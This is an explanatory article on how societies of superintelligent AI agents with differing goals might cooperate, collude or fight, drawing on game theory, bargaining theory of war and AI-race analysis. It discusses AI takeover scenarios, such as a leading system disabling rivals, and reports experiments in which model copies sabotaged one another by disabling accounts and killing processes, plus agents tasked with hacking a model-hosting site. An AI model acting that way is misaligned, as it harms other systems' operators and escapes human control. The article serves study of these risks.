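# Societies of superintelligent agents with different goals

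## What a society of superintelligent agents is

A society of superintelligent agents is a population of AI systems, each far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, that pursue different goals in the same world and so must take one another into account. No such society exists, but economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out a good deal about when idealised agents with different goals would trade, when they would fight over something they could have settled by agreement, and when they would join forces against a third party. More recently, researchers have begun to observe how language models interact in simulations and in real markets.

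A society of superintelligent agents requires a multipolar world, in which several powerful agents coexist and none can dictate to the others. The alternative is a singleton, a single decision-making agency that can prevent any challenge to itself. Which of the two is more likely is an open question.

### Agents and their goals

Economists call anything with preferences an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* applies the term to anything that consistently acts to make some outcomes more probable, whatever goes on inside it, so a person, a bee, a firm or a country can qualify.

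In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) considers talk of goals a figure of speech when applied to calculators and compilers, but not when applied to AI agents. Levine thinks it is increasingly useful to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance toward AI agents, which means treating them as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what they will do. In July 2026, for instance, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. An agent's beliefs matter as much as its goals. For example, a delivery drone with a friendly goal but an inaccurate map may leave a package on a highway.

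The standard way to write down a goal is a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes whose expected value (the average, weighted by probability) the agent maximises. It is not obvious that an agent's preferences should fit into one such function. The usual argument that they should is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it asks four things of an agent's preferences among them:

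- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: a small change in probabilities never causes an abrupt reversal.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If all four hold, there is a function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where ω runs over the outcomes. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant gives a function that represents the same preferences, so utility has no natural unit. The theorem also gives no way to compare one agent's units with another's, which is a difficulty when two agents want to divide a gain fairly.

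Levine gives selection as one reason why a real agent would meet the four conditions. An agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer, so competition may favour agents without that flaw. Levine also identifies the theory's assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback. A superintelligence would have a great deal of computing power, but no physical system can weigh every possible future, so the utility maximiser is an idealisation even for a superintelligence.

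The definition of a superintelligence doesn't specify its goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, agents would not come to share goals merely by becoming smarter. But the thesis is about which agents are possible, and it doesn't predict which goals training would actually produce. Rival companies training on much the same human writing might well produce systems whose goals look similar.

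Two goals diverge when they rank some outcomes differently, but this does not make them opposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red ones, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue ones. A swap leaves both better off because their tastes differ. If both preferred red, Rose would have no reason to trade. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, makes the related point that agents can be rivals even when their goals match in a sense, as when two agents each want the same prize for themselves. Agents share a goal in the useful sense only if they rank every outcome identically, like team-mates who win or lose together.

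### When a population counts as a society

Much existing software runs as groups of agents, but few people would call most of it a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a population of AI agents must have to count as a society. First, the agents must have individual objectives, which they could pursue even against each other or the system as a whole. Second, they must share rules that determine what they may do, what they can see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a violation. Third, they must be autonomous, making most decisions themselves even if a user sets the broad aim. Fourth, the population must be large, and its interactions must last and change over time, so that patterns emerge that could not be inferred from studying each agent separately.

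A coding team made up of a planner agent, an executor and a reviewer does not meet the first condition. The three do different jobs, but none has its own objective that could conflict with the others', and Lee and colleagues treat the whole team as the smallest unit that acts independently. The number of agents can therefore differ from the number of programs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to view a group as one agent, partly out of concern that several simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually.

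Trading algorithms on a financial exchange come closer to being a society, because there are a great many of them, they serve separate firms that each want a profit, and they operate under strict rules. Lee and colleagues still exclude them because the algorithms rigidly execute strategies that humans wrote; if there is a society here, its members are the firms. Excluding them seems right when the strategies are fixed, but it is less clear for software that learns from how its rivals react. Lee and colleagues list making autonomy measurable among the field's open technical problems.

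A market of profit-seeking agents that make their own decisions comes closest to such a society. The agents' goals differ even though all of them want profit, because each wants its own and would undermine the market to get it. Such a market would qualify if it had a platform with rules and a large enough population. Two or three agents haggling over a price would be too few, and thousands of agents on the open internet with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes would not qualify either. Lee and colleagues conclude that no AI society in the full sense exists yet.

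This list probably needs loosening for superintelligences. They would be autonomous almost by definition. But the rules Lee and colleagues have in mind come from a platform that hosts the agents, and it is far from clear that a human platform could contain agents much more capable than its designers. Whether such agents would make and enforce their own rules is one of the main points in dispute, so it would be odd to settle it by definition. A society may not need many agents either, since even four or five superintelligences could matter enormously. A more useful definition covers any group of superintelligent agents that have their own objectives and affect one another over time, with or without rules.

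### Games, equilibria and improvements

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which an agent has to anticipate what others will do to do well. Suppose Bill and Rose each have a cap and must decide independently, at the same moment, whether to keep it or give it to the other. Each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, so having both is worth 3 and having neither is worth 0. Bill's payoff comes first in each pair.

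| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for Bill either way, and the same is true for Rose. So they both keep and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had given. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to inform on each other. Any game has this form if its payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual refusal, and being exploited.

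Keep-and-keep is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The dilemma is that moving from there to the swap would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

This happens even if neither player is stupid, spiteful or badly informed, because each needs to know only its own payoffs. Replacing Bill and Rose with superintelligences therefore changes nothing if the options and payoffs stay the same. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise that nobody can enforce doesn't change the payoffs. Taking turns doesn't help either. If Bill hands over his cap first, Rose does best to keep both, so Bill, who can foresee this, keeps his. Changing the game can help, for example by adding a penalty for breaking promises, many future rounds in which to retaliate, or a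 way for each side to inspect how the other decides. Much of the theory of superintelligent societies is about which of these remedies such agents would have.

The prisoner's dilemma is also unusual in having only one equilibrium. In the game Hi-lo, two players each pick one of two options. They get 10 each if both pick the first, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria, even the poor one, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Sensible players would surely both pick the first option, and superintelligences presumably would too. Coordination is harder when the players rank the equilibria differently. Hammond and colleagues note that a resource can be split in many ways, and parties that insist on incompatible shares may end up in a conflict that none of them wanted.

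Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the way developers build AI creates a particular danger. Training mostly rewards success against fixed targets, such as benchmarks. But people, institutions and other AI systems respond when a system improves, and together they can settle into a good or a bad equilibrium. An extremely capable solver of fixed tasks has had no practice at steering that process, so Trivedi and colleagues expect it to be uncooperative. Their argument is weaker for a superintelligence that learned among adapting rivals, although that agent would also face several equilibria and need some way to choose among them. Equilibria are also, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "tools for analysis, not predictions".

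### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by how far the agents' objectives agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. Driving on the left or the right is safe if everyone uses the same side, but dangerous if they don't. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 was trained to follow the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so these results are weak evidence of how often current systems would fail, but the mechanism is general. Both models were competent, and they blocked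 the road because they had learned incompatible conventions.

Conflict is the failure of agents with partly overlapping objectives to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the emptying of a shared fishery. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Every system meets its objective, but fully booked restaurants stand partly empty while hundreds of people go without dinner.

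Agents collude when they cooperate even though others have good reason to want them to compete. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The higher margins are the evidence for collusion. The programs need not have exchanged messages, since each could have learned separately that undercutting the other was unprofitable.

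Greater intelligence should affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling each other. Conflict and collusion come from incentives, and more capable agents may make them worse. Being good at reaching and keeping agreements would help superintelligences avoid conflict, but it would presumably also help them collude.

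### Theorems, experiments and analogies

Since nobody can observe a superintelligent society, claims about one rest on indirect evidence of very uneven kinds.

Theorems about idealised agents carry over best to superintelligent ones, because a theorem holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, however clever. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots do cooperate, but they can read each other's code completely, and in the basic version they search through proofs of unlimited length. Whether real superintelligences would be in a similar position is a separate, empirical question. Many of these theorems also show only that something can happen. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents, each safe alone, can form an unsafe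 system. We therefore can't infer that a system is safe because each agent in it is, but the proof doesn't show how often such systems are unsafe.

Unlike theoretical work, experiments on current models involve real agents, which sometimes do things no theorist had built in. Their limits come partly from their design. In the review by Lee and colleagues, the 10,000 agents in one simulation had cooperative goals, while market experiments with rival goals often had only two agents and a fixed protocol. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many participants, but its public posts do not show how much the agents decide and how much their users do. A larger limit is that current models are far less capable than a superintelligence. An experiment can prove that a behaviour is possible and help find its causes. However, how often today's models do something is a poor guide to how often far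 more capable agents would, although a trend that persists over several generations of models deserves some weight.

Arguments by analogy start from agents with a long record, such as animals, people, firms and states. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a recent example, argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and that truly intelligent AI agents would have to be just as flexible and opportunistic. Many scenarios in which an AI seizes power assume instead that it has one overriding goal. The premise about humans is plausible, but the step to AI is weaker because it requires that our mixed motives come from being intelligent and not from having evolved. Reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, scores actions with an explicit numerical reward, which has no close equivalent in human evolution. But as Levine notes, trained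 agents often fail to adopt that reward as their goal, so this difference doesn't settle whether AI agents would have a single goal.

Price collusion among algorithms is perhaps the topic on which the three kinds of evidence agree most. Economists have long studied cartels among human firms, collusive pricing is an equilibrium in theoretical models, and simple learning programs have reached collusive prices in simulated markets. The German petrol margins are also consistent with collusion. However, the algorithms in these studies were far weaker than a superintelligence, and each only had to set a price.

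## Whether there would be one superintelligence or many

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, emphasises that such an agency would be strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, such as arms races.

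Many minds could meet this definition together, without a dictator. A democratic world republic would qualify. So would a moral code whose followers favoured one another, if they could detect and punish violations well enough that joining was in everyone's interest. An enforced treaty could also qualify if it covered enough of what its members do, but a treaty that only banned one type of weapon would not. Even a world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

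Superintelligent agents with different goals could live in a singleton as well as in a multipolar world. In a singleton, an authority above them would settle their disputes, as a state does for its citizens. In a multipolar world, they would have to settle disputes themselves or build something that could.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and to better surveillance, though he notes that cryptography could make central control harder. His view allows for a multipolar period first, which might end in conquest, a treaty or a merger of the rivals into a joint successor.

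### How far ahead the leader is

In the argument for an early single winner, one developer pulls ahead, its lead grows because its AI speeds up its research, and it uses that lead to stop everyone else. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other advantage sufficient for complete world domination.

Recent leads in AI have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what language models can do, for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, the next-longest lead had lasted a little over three months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer the top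 model to the fourth only about 53% of the time.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on 3 December 2026. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap between countries is wider than the gap between the top companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as 14.

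These figures all compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer hoping to win outright would also have good reason to keep its best system private, so public rankings could look close while one developer's lead was growing.

### Whether a lead would grow

A three-month lead means little if progress is steady, but it could mean a lot if progress is very fast. In a draft paper on whether one or many superintelligences would shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom's book. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which most of the improvement comes from the AI's own work, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead, it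 reaches strong superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

If the leader were three months ahead, which is close to the longest lead since GPT-4, the rival would only just have reached the crossover at that moment. So if takeoff is as fast as in the example, today's leads could be long enough to produce a huge gap in capability. If the same increase in capability took ten years, a three-month lead would hardly matter.

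Economies of scale might widen the gap between developers. A developer with more computing power can put more AI systems to work on research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that better AI also attracts investment, which pays for more and better hardware.

But this loop might not leave everyone else behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite the argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. Followers can also distil a leader's model, which means training their own on its outputs, or steal it. AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced states. Both distillation and theft may become harder,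 however. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, links a possible Chinese lag of up to nine months partly to a crackdown on distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that better algorithms may escape the diminishing returns.

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues from the history of technology that new inventions usually spread because their owners gain most by selling them widely. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, but a project that spent a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, so Christiano's argument is probably somewhat weaker now.

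So far the evidence fits diffusion better than a runaway lead. AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues point out, yet leads have shortened since 2023. But this evidence presumably predates the crossover, and the argument for a single winner is mostly about what happens after it.

### Turning a lead into control

A leader would still have to convert its advantage into control over the others. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a developer with a decisive advantage could forcibly stop all other AI programmes and so make its dominance permanent. Whether it could do so in time is a question that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat with a simple model. Let A be the time an AI needs to prepare an attack that permanently disables a rival, D the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L the rival's lag. If the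 two are otherwise equally fast, a single winner emerges when

A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, a rival that is 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 18, and both it and the leader survive. If the rival is 93 days behind, the attack comes about two months before its defence is ready. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, even a one-day lead is enough for the attack to succeed. Today's developers are close together, but that doesn't guarantee a multipolar world, because a three-month gap is small if attacks take years to prepare and enormous if they take a week.

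Nobody knows these durations for superintelligences. In cybersecurity, attackers seem to have the edge when both sides invest little, because a defender is unlikely to find the same flaw the attacker found. With heavy investment, which superintelligences would presumably make, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws and may gain the edge.

More rivals also make a single winner less likely in this model, since the leader must beat each rival before that rival can defend itself. An agent that is unsure whether it leads has another reason to defend rather than attack, and this uncertainty seems realistic since several companies are almost level. The model assumes that the agents can't bargain to avoid a fight, which may be wrong. Weaker rivals could also form a coalition against the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* restates and disputes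 this argument.

If states back the leading systems, nuclear deterrence matters too. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's efforts. Other sceptics argue that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics would delay their manufacture. A state that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leading state's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also compare speculation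 about disarming a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them, which is a fair reason to distrust confident answers on either side.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if progress is very rapid, the leading country could lose control of its own AI, and then no country would hold a decisive advantage. This is a good reason for governments not to race, but the escaped AI could itself become the single winner, so it gives no reason to expect many superintelligences.

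If current trends continue, several developers seem likely to reach superintelligence within months of one another. It is much less clear whether several superintelligences would still exist a few years later.

### Which world is safer for humans

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humans have roughly a 10% chance of a safe outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be aligned, so humans will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. Even without many advocates, humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

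Bostrom's worry about singletons supports the same conclusion. When one state fails, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but a failed singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this. A good singleton, however, could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space, which a multipolar world might be unable to do.

How much safety the extra systems add depends on what an aligned minority can achieve. If each system has a 30% chance of being aligned, a world with one system has a 30% chance of being safe. The table uses the same 30% chance to show how likely safety is with five equally powerful systems, depending on how many must be aligned to protect humans. In the "fully correlated" column, either all five are aligned or none is, perhaps because their developers relied on the same flawed method. The "partly correlated" column assumes a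 50% chance that the systems are fully correlated and a 50% chance that they are independent.

| Aligned systems needed | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| At least two | 47% | 39% | 30% |
| At least three | 16% | 23% | 30% |

The chance that all five independent systems are misaligned is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance that at least one is aligned. Five systems are therefore far safer than one if a single aligned system is enough to protect humans, though correlation between the systems reduces the benefit. If humans need a majority of the systems to be aligned, five independent systems are more dangerous than one, and correlation reduces the danger. Which row applies depends partly on the balance between attack and defence, since a lone protector can do more when defence is easy.

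The risk of lasting conflict between AIs lowers the figures for five systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humans could become civilian casualties of a long war, even if many of the AIs were aligned. If one independent protector is enough, five systems remain safer than one unless the chance of such a war exceeds 64%. If humans need two protectors, the threshold drops to 36%. Both thresholds assume that war is equally likely however many systems are aligned, and that it is always fatal to humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not estimate how likely such a war is, and they accept that a high enough chance would reverse their conclusion.

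The example also treats alignment as all or nothing and ignores the possibility that misaligned systems would join forces. It gives each system the same 30% chance of being aligned whether there is one system or five, although Rendall and colleagues expect a race between developers to erode safety practices. If the chances are independent and one protector is enough, each system's chance could fall to about 7% before five systems became as dangerous as a single system at 30%. That is a wide margin, but it depends on the most favourable assumptions in the table.

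### Whether copies are one agent or many

A company could run a million copies of one model at the same time, and it isn't obvious whether these would be one agent or a million. Copies do tend to act alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model came online together to make a game, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

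Agents can act alike without sharing a goal. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma has its own score, and agents that cared only about the group's total would have had no reason to defect together. Similar behaviour can also create conflict when resources are scarce. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

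In a further experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though models of its class often locked the others out first. Although the copies had identical weights (the numbers set by training), they fought because their instructions conflicted.

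Whether copies of an AI count as one agent or many depends on where their goals come from. If different users direct them, they are many agents. Grace notes that an AI could surpass the rest of humanity in total capability without being a single strategic unit, because different parties would control its instances. But if training gives every copy the same final goal, and that goal is about the world rather than the copy's own success, the copies are one agent for strategic purposes. A million copies that all want a forest preserved have no reason to fight over which of them preserves it, but they would have a reason to fight if each wanted to own the forest. Under Bostrom's broad sense of "agency", copies that truly shared a goal would be a singleton if nobody else could challenge them, even without a war or a treaty.

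Correlated behaviour matters for safety even when goals differ. A training flaw that makes one copy misaligned will probably affect all of them, so a million copies may offer little more protection than a single system. Models from rival companies should be less alike. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than in its experiments because their backgrounds will differ, but it still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more similarly than humans would. The independent column of the table therefore probably overstates the benefit of having at least one aligned system, even for systems from different developers.

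## Why agents that could bargain might still fight

The safety that several superintelligences would offer depends partly on whether they would fight one another, and it isn't obvious why they would. A war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree to the likely result without fighting. Humans go to war anyway, and political scientists have a fairly precise account of how this can happen even when neither side is stupid or bloodthirsty. Much of that account should apply to superintelligences, because it assumes little about the sides except that they are rational.

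### How the cost of war leaves room for a deal

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) models war as a costly lottery. Two states each want as much as possible of a prize, such as a territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but both suffer losses from the fighting.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any split that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any split that gives A less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. This bargaining range is 20 wide because the two sides would together lose 20 by fighting.

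If the whole prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning a war is p, and fighting would cause losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, the range of shares for A that both sides would accept over war runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. This range exists whenever war causes any loss. A change in relative strength moves the range but doesn't eliminate it. For example, if A had a 90% chance of winning and each side's loss were 0.1, the range would run from 0.8 to 1.

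The model rules out some familiar explanations of war. One is that each side expects to gain more than it loses by fighting. In the example, A expects to gain 50 from war, but that is no reason to fight if it could get 60 by negotiating. Another is that no world government exists to stop states from fighting. This explains why war is possible, but not why two states would choose it over a deal they both prefer.

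Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. He also treats each side as a single actor. Leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but Fearon sets such wars aside. An AI agent that fought with its user's money could have a similarly distorted view of the cost.

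### Private information

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 80%, while B puts A's chance at 40%. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and B expects 60 − 10 = 50. Neither will accept less than it expects from war, and together they expect 120, so no split of a prize of 100 is acceptable to both.

The table varies the example. A deal is possible if the figure in the last column is higher than the one before it.

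| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| 65% | 55% | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| 80% | 40% | 25 | 55 | 65 |

The range disappears only when the gap between the estimates, here 40 points, is larger than the war's combined damage to the two sides, so a mild disagreement still leaves room for a deal. The last row also shows that a more destructive war is easier to avoid, which is mildly reassuring about agents with very powerful weapons.

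On a standard view of rationality, which Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi, rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. So if A and B disagree, each must know something that the other doesn't. They could then pool what they know, settle on one estimate and find a deal. Private information therefore explains a fight only if the agents also have a reason not to share it.

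A side in a bargain has an incentive to bluff, because it gets a better deal if it seems stronger than it is. A side with a secret advantage may lose it by revealing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't use this knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and a convincing explanation of the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

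War can happen even if both sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and they agree that A would have a 60% chance of winning it all in a war. War would cost A 10. Only B knows whether war would cost it 10 or 30, and A thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 30. A can safely demand 70, which B will accept either way. Or it can demand 90, which B will accept only if war would cost it 30. If B's cost is 10, B will fight, and A will get 50 on average after subtracting its own cost. Demanding 90 is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A, which is more than 70, so A does it and runs a 40% risk of a war that neither side wants. B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would make the same announcement if its cost were high.

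To convince a rival that it is strong or determined, a side must send a signal that a weaker or less determined side would hesitate to send. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but it also makes war more likely. A state may even fight a war it expects to lose to convince others that it is hard to subdue, which is one reading of Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union. Such a reputation would be worth more among many superintelligences than among only two, because there would be more rivals to impress.

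### Deals that nobody can enforce

Even when both sides know everything, a deal may fail because one of them would later break it. In the simple version of the model, the deal enforces itself. If A holds 60 of the 100 and war is worth only 50 to it, A has no reason to attack. The deal stops enforcing itself if the prize is indivisible, power is shifting, or striking first gives a large advantage.

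The computer engineer Wei Dai gives an example with an indivisible prize, control of a whole country. Both sides know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over peacefully on nine of the ten numbers. Both would save the trillion dollars, and B would keep the same one-in-ten chance of staying independent. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from attacking anyway, and it would still win that war nine times out of ten. B's chance of defeat under the deal is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B would rather fight at once and keep its 10% chance, as long as its independence is worth more to it than about ten trillion dollars. (Below that figure, even the original 10% chance wouldn't repay the cost of the war, and B would simply surrender.)

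B could instead give up without a roll in return for a payment that compensates it for the lost chance. This doesn't work either, because A can take the payment back once it controls B.

Fearon doubts that many prizes are indivisible. States can add money or other concessions to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Wei Dai's example supports this, since the die roll would have settled the dispute if both sides had been bound by the result.

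A shift in power can lead to war even when the prize is easy to divide. Suppose A and B divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Each side still loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 20% this year but will be 80% next year. A will be able to demand 90 next year, because B could expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting. If B attacks now, it expects 80% of 200, minus 10, which is 150. If it waits, it gets at most 110, even if A gives it all of this year's 100, so B attacks.

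Both would prefer a deal that gave B 80 in each year. B would get 160 instead of 150, and A would get 40 instead of the 30 it can expect from war. A would promise this, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise. B attacks because it expects a bad peace, even if it does not fear invasion. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

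The danger of fighting grows with the size and speed of a shift in power. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* notes that such shifts can give one side a reason to attack early and another a reason to wait. Few human rivals have faced a shift as abrupt as the one that could occur if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. A lead of a few months could then turn near-equality into dominance, and everyone would expect it.

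An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A wins with probability 75% if it attacks first but only 45% if B does. A can get 65 on average from a surprise attack, and B can get 45 from one of its own. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to open war, but each would do better by agreeing to the split and then attacking. The prospect of future dealings can't deter this as it might in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. In general, no split is stable if the first-strike advantage, here 30 points, exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war, here 20.

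Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely large enough among states to rule out every stable deal. The European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, so the weapons can't have made war inevitable. A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the range of stable deals, which makes bluffing and miscalculation more dangerous. Superintelligences fighting by cyberattack might have a larger first-strike advantage than armies do, or none, depending on how well they had secured their systems.

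### Whether superintelligences could avoid the waste

Every case so far depends on the two sides being unable to do something, such as prove what they know or bind themselves to a promise. Superintelligences might be able to do both, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, expects that they will. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he expects them to reach agreements that minimise conflict and give each party at least as much of what it values as it could have got by fighting.

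In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check whether a promise is sincere. If their minds were too hard to read, the AIs might redesign themselves to be more legible, or jointly build a new AI that both trusted to represent them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but they think the benefits could be enormous. The bargaining model supports this view, since two agents that stand to waste 20 on a war would gain by spending anything less than 20 on a way to trust each other.

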